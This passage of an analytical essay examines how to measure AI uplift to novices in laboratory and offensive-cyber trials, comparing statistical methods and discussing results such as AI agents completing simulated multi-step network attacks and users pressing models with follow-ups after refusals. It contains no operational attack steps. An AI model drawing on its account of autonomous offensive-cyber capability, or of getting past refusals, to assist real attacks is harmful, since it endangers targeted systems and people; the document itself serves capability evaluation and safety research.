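The vertical bar means "given that". The effect of AI, dₖ, can now differ from step to step. Applied to the two versions of the invented task, the models give these odds ratios:

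| Stage | AI helps throughout: reaching the stage | AI helps throughout: passing it once there | AI helps only at the start: reaching the stage | AI helps only at the start: passing it once there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Finished | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.0 |

When AI helps only at the start, the odds of reaching the later stages still rise, because more people get through the early stage. The continuation-ratio model compares the arms at each step only among people who reached that step, so in this case it correctly shows no effect after the early stage. This comparison also removes much of the problem with treating the 22 steps in the laboratory trial as separate successes.

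The drawback is that the comparison is no longer randomised after the first step. Suppose each arm has 40 skilled and 60 unskilled people, and the task has a planning stage followed by a hands-on stage. All the skilled people pass the planning stage with or without AI. Ten of the unskilled people pass it without AI, and 40 pass it with AI. At the hands-on stage, half of the skilled people and a tenth of the unskilled people who reach it succeed, with or without AI.

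In the internet arm, 50 people reach the hands-on stage and 21 (42 per cent) succeed. In the AI arm, 80 people reach it and 24 (30 per cent) succeed. More people finish with AI, and AI has no effect on the hands-on work itself. It appears to make people worse at that work because it helped weaker people reach the hands-on stage.

The cloning results could partly reflect this. Of the people who passed the milestone, 14 of 18 in the internet arm finished (78 per cent), compared with 12 of 22 in the AI arm (55 per cent). AI may have given bad advice at the end, it may have helped less able people reach the milestone, or the gap may be due to chance. Counts like these cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could do so by randomising people again at the start of the later step, or by having everyone attempt it from the same starting point.

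The proportional odds model includes every participant in both arms, so it gives a fair test of whether AI changes how far people get. The continuation-ratio model gives a better indication of where the change happens, but its estimates for later steps need more caution.

### What stroke trials learned

Medical researchers have faced this choice for decades. Most stroke trials measure recovery on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). For a long time, researchers normally picked a pass mark, such as a score of 0 or 1, and compared the shares of patients who reached it.

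A pass mark can miss changes that would matter greatly to patients. *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials* gives the example of a patient who improves from 5 to 3 on the modified Rankin Scale, going from being bedridden to moving about independently. Under a pass mark of 0 or 1, both outcomes are failures. Evidence also suggests that the grades in between carry information. Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Ordinal vs dichotomous analyses of modified Rankin Scale*, followed 1,607 stroke patients and found that the full scale at three months was more strongly related to death within five years than either of two common pass marks.

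The gain in efficiency can be large. In SCAST, a major trial of blood pressure reduction, using the full scale was equivalent to more than doubling the number of patients, according to *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale*. Even so, practice was slow to change. Of the 42 relevant trials published between 2007 and 2014 that Nunn, Bath and Gray (2016) found in *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials*, 25 used a pass mark and only eight kept the full scale.

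A single pass mark can have more statistical power than the full scale. *Comparison of multistate Markov modeling with contemporary outcomes in a reanalysis* reanalyzed a trial of a clot-dissolving drug in which most of the benefit came at the boundary between scores of 1 and 2. A pass mark at that boundary had the most power, because the other grades added mainly noise. The same would be true of an uplift trial if AI helped people past one step that stops most of those who reach it, and researchers knew beforehand which step it was.

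Researchers can also choose between the two accepted analyses, and some have chosen late. The SCAST team did not finalise its analysis plan until shortly before it closed the database. *Update on the Preventive Antibiotics in Stroke Study (PASS)* explains that the trial planned to use a pass mark but recruited patients too slowly, so the team proposed switching to the full scale while the trial was still running. The team gave its reasons openly, and a change made before anyone has seen the results by arm need not cause bias. But readers have to trust that nobody had seen them, a problem that a single obvious endpoint avoids.

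#### A disputed result

NXY-059, a drug meant to protect the brain after a stroke, is an instructive case for uplift trials. The SAINT I trial enrolled 1,722 patients and found that the drug significantly improved scores across the disability scale but did not improve a separate measure of neurological function. A larger trial, SAINT II, then enrolled 3,306 patients and found no difference in disability at 90 days, according to NEJM Clinician. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute stroke* (2008) combined the two trials and concluded that the drug was ineffective.

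Mandava, Krumpelman and colleagues (2013), in *Quantification of Errors in Ordinal Outcome Scales Using Shannon Entropy*, partly blame the scale. Doctors who grade the same patient often disagree, especially about the middle grades. Using published data on these disagreements, Mandava and colleagues simulated the grading of patients from 35 trials. On average, 26 per cent of patients received the wrong grade on the full scale, but only 7 per cent fell on the wrong side of a pass mark between 1 and 2. They calculated that SAINT I would have needed 24 per cent more patients to make up for grading errors.

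The comparison is somewhat biased against the full scale, because it counts an error of one grade as much as an error of several. Mandava and colleagues still found more errors on the full scale after trying to adjust for the extra information it contains. They cite an earlier calculation by Whitehead, in which a uniform error rate of 20 per cent on a four-grade scale raised the number of patients needed by more than 60 per cent. Going from two grades to six normally reduces that number by about 23 per cent, so grading errors can cancel the entire benefit of a finer scale.

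However, grading errors are a weak explanation for the SAINT I result itself. The trial was blinded, so errors should have affected both arms about equally, and such errors tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. Mandava and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, and chance is the simplest. SAINT II analysed the full scale in the same way and found no difference, so the method could give the right answer. The mistake would have been to rely on one positive ordinal result that other measures did not support. Relying on the laboratory trial's exploratory results on partial progress would be much the same mistake.

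#### Where the comparison breaks down

Each grade on the disability scale matters to the patient, whether or not the patient fully recovers. When someone builds a weapon, however, the steps before the last one do no harm in themselves. Long and colleagues suggest giving each category on an ordinal scale a numerical value, or utility, to reflect how much it matters. If an uplift trial gave all the value to the final step, the scale would measure only whether participants completed the task.

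There are two possible replies to this. First, partial progress might predict later success, in which case the earlier steps deserve some value as an imperfect surrogate for completion. Second, researchers might not need to value the steps at all if they only want to know whether AI helps novices do this kind of work. If novices get further with AI, that is direct evidence that it helps, and a trial can detect this difference with fewer people. The result would not show how many more people can finish, but it would be a good reason to run a larger trial to find out.

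### What a step really records

All of this assumes that reaching a step means what its label suggests. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tested that assumption on one step of the cloning task, using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting the hands-on work, and could work out the answer entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step because later success depended on it, they expected the models to be good at it, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

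In the AI arm, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of those 60 as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 people completed the task. It looked as if nearly everyone had a workable plan but most lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

The coding was too generous. Many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were correct. Under a rule that ignored wrong choices, a person who requested everything on the list would have passed. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong materials, including the four whom Hong and colleagues had already coded as incorrect. Another four had used the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

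| AI users who requested materials (60 people) | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Did not have a workable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who failed did so at the hands-on stage, but after recoding, 31 of the 48 failed because they had the wrong plan. This matters for forecasting because a better model can correct a bad plan much more easily than it can improve someone's manual skill. Newer models have stopped making several of these mistakes, and the 2025 models were much less reliable when people worded their questions poorly. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

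The 41 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as" that. It comes from 29 people, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 26 to 59 per cent. The people who found the right plan were probably more able than the others and might also have been better at the hands-on work. Coding only the last attempt may also push the figure up, because someone who began with the right plan, failed through poor technique and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.

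If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The success rate for the whole AI arm would have been 32 per cent instead of 16, compared with 18 per cent in the internet arm. Fixing the advice would probably have produced a smaller gain, for the reasons above, but the calculation shows roughly how much a single planning step could have lowered the success rate.

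These counts cover only the AI arm, so they do not show whether AI helped or hindered people at either stage. Researchers would need to recode the internet arm in the same way to find out. Until they do, the step is doubtful evidence of uplift, because the original rule could have favoured one arm. For instance, a model that listed many possible materials would have raised its users' scores on this step without improving their plans.

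The recoding changed every figure except the number of successes, which stayed at 12. Hong and colleagues had checked the finished products against an objective standard, so rereading the notebooks could not change who had succeeded. But the success count did not show why the other 48 people failed, and the first attempt to explain their failures from the step data identified the wrong cause.

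## Does early progress predict later success?

Measuring partial progress gives a warning only if progress is connected to finishing. Two claims about that connection are easy to confuse. The first is that people who get further are more likely to finish, and the second is that a model that helps people get further will also increase the number who finish.

People who get further through a task are nearly always more likely to complete it. If everyone must pass ten steps in order, nobody who stops at step four can finish, so people who reach step eight will succeed more often, even if the AI is useless. An early warning depends on a different claim, that AI which improves early progress also improves final success. Researchers can test that only by measuring the effect of AI on both.

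### Lessons from surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early or easily measured outcome that researchers use in place of the one that matters. Cancer researchers usually want to know whether a treatment prolongs life, but a trial that measures survival needs many patients and a long follow-up, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains. Uplift researchers have a similar problem because few novices finish the task.

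The classic warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial took patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Patients given either of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, died at more than twice the rate of patients given the placebo. Irregular beats did predict death, and the drugs did reduce the irregular beats, but the drugs also did harm in some other way.

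An uplift trial could go wrong in the same way. If a model gives people a confident but mistaken plan, they may start the hands-on work sooner and pass more early steps, but later fail because the plan was wrong. The cloning results in the laboratory trial are weak evidence of this, though they could be due to chance.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that a trustworthy surrogate would have to meet. It should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint", in his words, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes. Prentice wrote his central condition for the time until an event such as death. For a yes-or-no outcome like finishing, it becomes:

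P(finish | S, AI) = P(finish | S)

Here the surrogate, S, is how far a person has got by some early date. Once we know S, knowing whether the person had AI should not improve our estimate of their chance of finishing. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the true outcome, and that an effect on the surrogate change the average risk of that outcome.

AI could break the central condition by helping people late in the process, for example with troubleshooting in the final week. It could also do so by bringing less skilled people to the later steps, as in the earlier example of a planning stage followed by a hands-on stage. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of this sort, which affect both the surrogate and the final outcome.

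Few single trials are large enough to check the central condition, even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 reporting guideline, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". An uplift trial in which only a handful of participants in each arm finish is even less likely to be able to check the condition.

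### The RAND cyber trial

Outside biology, the most relevant evidence comes from a trial of offensive cyber tasks that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI.

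The team reported results separately for novices and for "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The challenges included three attack chains, each a sequence of questions leading to a complete simulated attack. A trial with this design can measure both how far people get and whether they finish.

AI's estimated effect on completion rates was generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may be narrowing skill gaps, as other studies have found, but describe the evidence as limited.

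If novices made up half of each arm (about 39 people per arm) and 30 per cent of those without AI finished the easiest chain, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The difference between 18 and 5 points would be even less certain, because it combines the errors of both estimates.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Some early steps in the laboratory trial also required little more than a willingness to start.

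Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither speed-up was statistically significant, and both figures exclude participants who failed, so they could be misleading if AI changed who finished.

The models also refused at least one request from half of the AI users, and 40 per cent of those users needed three or more follow-ups. Unlike the laboratory trial, this trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards in place, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

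This trial doesn't show that early progress fails to lead to finishing. Almost nobody in either arm finished the harder chains, so there were hardly any completions to predict. On the easiest chain, where finishing was possible, the estimates for novices were positive for both the first questions and completion. We would expect this if early gains carry through, but it is also compatible with chance.

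### What a bottleneck does to an early gain

A bottleneck step is one that stops most of the people who reach it. Suppose 1,000 novices in each arm of a trial attempt a task. Without AI, 400 get started and 200 reach the bottleneck. Of those 200, 10 get past it, and 8 of those 10 finish. The table compares this with three ways AI might help.

| | Get started | Reach the bottleneck | Pass it | Finish |
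|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 200 | 10 | 8 |
| AI doubles the number who start, and the extra people are as able as the rest | 800 | 400 | 20 | 16 |
| AI doubles the number who start, but none of the extra people can pass the bottleneck | 800 | 400 | 10 | 8 |
| AI helps only at the bottleneck, where the pass rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent | 400 | 200 | 40 | 32 |

If the extra people are as able as the others, the number of finishers doubles. But a gain of 40 percentage points at the start shrinks to 0.8 points by the end, and a trial would need about 2,900 people per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the final gain. If the extra people can't pass the bottleneck, the gain disappears. Most trials probably fall between these two cases, since people who need AI to get started are likely to be weaker on average but still have some chance of passing the bottleneck.

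Early progress is identical whether the extra people are as able as the rest or none of them can pass the bottleneck, so no measure of early progress can distinguish the two cases. The average number of stages passed is also nearly the same, at 1.24 in the first case and 1.22 in the second, compared with 0.62 without AI.

When AI helps only at the bottleneck, the average number of stages passed rises by less than a tenth, from 0.62 to 0.67, while the number of finishers quadruples. A trial that watched early progress would miss this. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that measurement focus on "key bottleneck tasks" for a similar reason, because a small amount of uplift there could quickly lead to more successful attacks. It would also be cheaper. Detecting the rise in finishers from 0.8 to 3.2 per cent would take about 530 people per arm, but a trial that started everyone at the bottleneck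 could detect a rise from 5 to 20 per cent with fewer than 75. (The pass rates might be lower in such a trial, because it would include people who would never have got that far unaided.)

Early gains may still matter outside a trial, because AI can also change how many people try. A trial doesn't measure this, since it recruits a fixed number of people who have already agreed to try. If twice as many equally able people start and the bottleneck stops the same share of them, twice as many will succeed. This is presumably why Aguirre and colleagues urge developers to avoid enabling "new would-be attackers", even though their trial found little effect on finishing.

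#### What happened to the harder chains

In the trial, people with chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every one in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and the human operators did little except deal with frozen processes.

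It would have been right to treat the early gains in the RAND trial as a warning, while counting finishers would have given almost no warning on those chains. But this is a single case, and the bottleneck was overcome because an agent took over the work, not because novices with chatbots gradually got further. The trial's results on early questions gave no indication of when that would happen.

### AI agents working alone

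Researchers have much more data on whether partial progress comes before success when AI systems work without people. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Results for other models appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and in a 2026 joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

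| Model | Released | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models in the July 2026 assessment | – | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

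(The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate because it comes from AISI's statement that GLM-5.2 got equally far.)

The average number of steps completed rose from about 11 to 16 before any model finished. This gave some warning that a count of complete runs would not have, since that count was zero for both Opus models and then jumped to three in ten. But the warning was short, because only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

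The average number of steps completed rose by about five in the three months between the two Opus models. At that rate, a typical run would have reached step 32 near the end of 2026, but the first complete run came in April. Some runs succeed long before the average run does, so predicting the first success requires knowing how much runs vary as well as their average progress.

The rise in average steps from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview is partly a result of completed runs, not an early sign of them. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about step 18, only two steps more than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs averaged about step 15, slightly below the average for Opus 4.6, which never finished. With ten runs per model, the difference between one complete run and none could easily be luck. Still, reporting incomplete runs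 separately would probably be more informative than a single average.

GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of fast early progress that did not continue. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. AISI points out that the step counts cannot show why. The model may have lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

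The first version of Mythos Preview also got stuck on AISI's other cyber range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It stalled in the ordinary computer network that came before those systems, so its failure was not evidence about whether it could attack them. A newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

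#### Running out of budget

A model can also fail to finish because its testers stop it too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were among the oldest models it tested, at most 10 million, though they would probably have failed with a larger budget too.

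A budget too small to finish the task can still be large enough to separate better models from worse ones, which strengthens the case for recording steps. Comparisons of step counts are fair only at equal budgets, though. Time limits cause the same problem in human trials, where eight weeks in the laboratory or eight hours on a cyber challenge may be too short for some people who would have finished eventually.

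A model can also earn a partial score without ever reaching the final milestone. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities that gives models credit for each successive milestone they reach. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, but Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running code of its choice on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The score correctly ranks Kimi K3 below those models, but a reader who saw only "32 per cent" might assume that it succeeded about a third of the time.

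### Estimating success from milestones

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tried to calculate an agent's chance of finishing directly from its partial progress. They divided a task into ordered milestones, placed the agent at the start of each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and estimated the chance of passing it. Multiplying these chances gives an estimate for the whole task:

P(finish) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

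Testing each milestone separately lets researchers estimate success rates too low to observe directly. On one task with four milestones, two of the models Phuong and colleagues tested failed all ten attempts at every milestone. From those 40 failures per model, they calculated that the chance of completing the task in one attempt was probably below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the entire task would have put the limit at only about 1 in 12, under similar statistical assumptions. The milestone-based limit is lower because the researchers assumed that an agent can finish only by passing each milestone in turn.

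Estimating an agent's success rate from its performance on milestones can produce a figure that is too low. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could sometimes complete, with 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When success required the right answer at every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5 per cent interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because the agents were reaching correct answers by routes that the milestones did not cover.

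Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a natural order, so they expected the bias to be worse in realistic work. Their result is more than two years old and comes from models far weaker than today's, but the problem is in the method and would affect any model that can find its own route. A novice in an uplift trial might also skip a step the researchers thought essential, and an ordinal score would then place that person too low.

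Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that an agent could not complete even in parts. An expert chose the most promising of several next actions suggested by the agent, and the estimate fell as the expert had to look further down the list. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more severely than the first. The formula multiplies the estimate by at most a half at each choice, even if the expert takes the agent's first suggestion. An agent that needed no correction over ten choices would receive an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

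#### Whether a failure erases progress

The value of early progress also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes, one where a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning and one where the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only that attempt.

Suppose a task has four milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the agent can make 20 attempts in all. If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 0.15 per cent. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes among the 20 attempts, and its chance is about 13 per cent. Keeping progress makes the agent nearly 90 times as likely to finish, even though its success rate at each milestone is the same.

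Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the task on which Phuong and colleagues had seen 40 failures. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make before they could no longer be 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of finishing was 1 per cent or less. The limit is 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but ten if the agent keeps its progress.

Real attackers will often keep at least some of their progress. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Laboratory workers can lose a batch of cells and have to start again, but they keep what they have learned.

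These calculations also assume that the chance of success at a milestone never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example in which this assumption fails. Suppose one agent in ten succeeds at everything and the others always fail. Each of two milestones then has a 10 per cent success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 per cent chance of passing both, but 10 per cent of agents do. People similarly differ in ability, and they improve with practice, so multiplying milestone rates is likely to underestimate how many novices finish, as it did for the core tasks in the laboratory trial.

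### From models to people

The step counts for AI agents suggest that partial progress comes before success, but this may not hold for people using AI. When a new model gets further in a cyber range than the previous one, it has usually improved in many ways, and the same improvements help with both step 5 and step 25. In an uplift trial, only the model improves, not the people using it. If the early steps depend on advice and the later ones on manual skill, a better model could keep helping people with the early steps without helping them with the later ones.

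People and AI agents also differ in motivation. Aguirre and colleagues think motivation may explain part of the early gain among novices. Enthusiasm that gets someone through the first questions may not last through a long and frustrating task. AI agents can also fail to persist, but AISI can measure how often by running the same model ten times under identical conditions. Researchers can't do this with a person, because the person remembers the first attempt.

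The range results also lack a comparison group, so although they show that more capable models get further and finish more often, they don't measure how much uplift those models provide. A model's score could rise a lot while its users gained little.

These differences matter less when the AI does nearly all the work. The operators of Claude Code supplied no expertise, so the agent's performance was a good guide to what a novice could achieve with it. For attacks an agent can carry out entirely on a computer, step counts from agents may be a better early signal than the progress of people using chatbots. They are a poor substitute for human trials of laboratory work, because someone still has to handle the materials.

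### What would validate partial progress

To validate partial progress as a surrogate, researchers would need several trials, with successive models, that record both how far people get and how many finish. Medical researchers adopted the same approach because single trials had too little power to test Prentice's central condition. Each trial gives one estimate of the effect of AI on progress and one of its effect on completion, and the question is whether the two move together:

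Cᵢ = a + b·Sᵢ + error

In trial i, Sᵢ is the effect of AI on progress and Cᵢ is its effect on completion, both measured as log odds ratios. If the slope b is positive and the errors are small, larger effects on progress go with larger effects on completion. If the intercept a is also close to zero, an AI model that does not help people get further will not help them finish either.

An early signal has to meet a harder test than a surrogate in medicine, which predicts the effect of the same treatment on the true outcome. The early signal has to predict what will happen with a later model. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the effect on progress in one trial with the effect on completion in the next. Even if progress predicted completion with the same model, it could fail to predict completion with a new model that suddenly removed a bottleneck.

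The trials would have to use the same tasks, steps and time limits, and similar participants. Otherwise, differences between trials could be mistaken for differences between models. They would also need tasks that some people can finish, because a trial in which nobody finishes gives no estimate of Cᵢ. Including at least one easier task, as the RAND trial did, would help.

Even a strong relationship would take years to establish. If ten trials showed a correlation of 0.8 between the two effects, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. At two trials a year, the rate Righetti proposes, ten trials would take five years. Researchers could learn faster by comparing the effects on separate tasks within each trial, although results from the same participants are not independent.

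The laboratory trial and the RAND trial cannot be combined to estimate b because they used different tasks and definitions of progress, and neither measured the effect on completion precisely. For now, an increase in early progress is a good reason to test the next bottleneck directly, but it is not strong enough evidence to forecast how many more people will finish.

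## Speed and the learning curve

Researchers can also compare novices by how long they take to finish. Two arms may have the same number of finishers, but those in one arm may finish weeks earlier, and speed could matter to an attacker with limited money or patience. Finishing sooner doesn't necessarily mean learning faster, which is improving more with each attempt. People also finish sooner if they know more at the start, make more attempts each week, or leave part of the work to the AI. Researchers therefore need data beyond finishing dates to measure learning.

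### Timing people who never finish

Suppose five people attempt a task in an eight-week trial. Ana finishes at the end of week 2, Chloe at the end of week 4, and Dev at the end of week 6. Ben leaves the trial at the end of week 3, and Ema is still trying when the trial ends. Ben's and Ema's completion times are right-censored, meaning we know only that Ben needed more than three weeks and Ema more than eight.

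The standard way to include people who leave before finishing is a Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of people still unfinished at each moment. People who leave early count among those still trying until they leave, and are excluded from later calculations. Each time somebody finishes, the analyst multiplies the current estimate by the share of those still trying who did not finish at that moment.

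| End of week | Still trying just before | Finish | Share who do not finish | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 27% |

The restricted mean survival time turns this curve into an average. ("Survival" comes from medicine, where the event is often death.) It is the area under the curve up to a chosen date, which equals the average time people spend unfinished during that period:

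(2 × 1.00) + (2 × 0.80) + (2 × 0.53) + (2 × 0.27) = 5.2 weeks

Averaging only the three finishers' times would give four weeks, which is too low because it leaves out the people who took longest. Counting both Ben and Ema as taking the full eight weeks would give 5.6 weeks.

The difference between 5.2 and 5.6 is due to Ben. A Kaplan-Meier curve assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if people leave because they are struggling. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues counted dropouts as failures in the completion analysis but censored them in the time analysis, which therefore estimates how long people would have taken if nobody had left. Similar numbers left each arm, so the choice probably had little effect on the comparison.

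Researchers also have to decide whether to time a task from the start of the trial or from the day the task opened. In the laboratory trial, the RNA task opened only at session 23 of 39. If a task opens on day 30, and AI users finish it on day 35 and the other arm on day 40, AI users take 12.5 per cent less time counting from the start of the trial but 50 per cent less counting from the day the task opened. The five-day difference is the same either way, so it is safer to report than the percentage.

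The end date also matters because it sets the time recorded for people who never succeed. In the micropipetting task, about four in five people succeeded, most within days, and the rest were counted in the average at around 50 days each. These few people create so much variation that the standard error of the difference between the arms would be about three days, so a comparison of average times could hardly detect that the median AI user was one day faster. This probably explains why the difference was significant in a test of the whole pattern of finishing times but not in a test of the averages.

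### Why it misleads to time only the finishers

Many studies report how long successful participants took, because those times are easy to collect. But if AI changes who finishes, the finishers in the two arms are different kinds of people.

Suppose each arm has 100 people and the trial lasts eight weeks. In the internet arm, the 20 most able people finish in four weeks and nobody else finishes. In the AI arm, the 20 most able people finish in three weeks, and AI also enables 20 weaker people to finish in seven.

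| | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finishers | 20 | 40 |
| Average time among finishers | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Average time with non-finishers counted as eight weeks | 7.2 weeks | 6.8 weeks |
| Time by which 20% of the arm had finished | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

AI made nobody slower, but the people who finished with it took a week longer on average than those who finished without it, because more of them were weak. Conversely, if AI led slow people to give up, the remaining finishers would look faster even if AI had saved nobody any time. The speed-ups from the RAND cyber trial could therefore be too high or too low.

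The measure in the last row of the table avoids this problem. It compares how long each arm took to reach the same share of finishers, and it includes every participant. Unlike the restricted mean, it also separates speed from the number of finishers. It fails only if one arm never reaches the chosen share, which could easily happen on tasks that few novices finish.

### Reaching the same standard in fewer hours

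If a trial scores everyone throughout, researchers can measure how soon one group matches another without waiting for anyone to finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned people to use one of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them all the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Each person had eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

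The design addresses problems METR had with an earlier one. In February, METR (2026) reported that its second study of software developers probably lacked data on the most active AI users. METR thinks this was mainly because developers expected more from AI than before, though it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents. A fixed task prevents this, and giving everyone an AI model should make it easier to recruit people who don't want to work without one.

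But the pilot has no group without AI, so it measures what a newer model adds to an older one, not uplift over the internet. It also tested researchers, who already have most of the skills that a novice lacks. The task gives quick feedback because anyone can run the program and time it, whereas a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an attempt has failed. The 1.8 figure is therefore weak evidence about how much time a novice would save on dangerous work.

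The size of a speed-up also depends on how fast people are still improving. Suppose people with the older model had cut the program's running time by 48 per cent after 4.4 hours and by 50 per cent after eight. A newer model would need to add only two percentage points at 4.4 hours to give a 1.8-fold speed-up. If people with the older model had instead gone from 30 to 50 per cent over the same period, the newer model would need to add 20 points. When performance has nearly levelled off, a small improvement can look like a large saving of time, so a report of a speed-up should also give the scores.

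### The shape of a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against practice. A simple version has a starting level, a rate of improvement and a ceiling:

P(n) = C − (C − S) × (1 − q)ⁿ

P(n) is the chance of success after n practice attempts, S is the chance on the first attempt, C is the ceiling, and q is the rate, meaning the fraction of the remaining gap that each attempt closes. If a person starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 90 per cent and closes a fifth of the gap each time, the first attempt adds 14 points, the second 11, and the fifth about 6, because the remaining gap keeps shrinking.

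*Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* argues that studies of training should use the learning rate as their main outcome wherever possible, because a single test at the end does not show how efficiently people reached their final level. This seems just as relevant to uplift trials, but a learning rate is harder to measure than a final score, partly because researchers disagree about the shape of the curve.

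The formula above is an exponential curve. The older view is that practice follows a power law, which Newell and Rosenbloom proposed as a general rule in 1981. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives it as:

Y = aX⁻ᵇ

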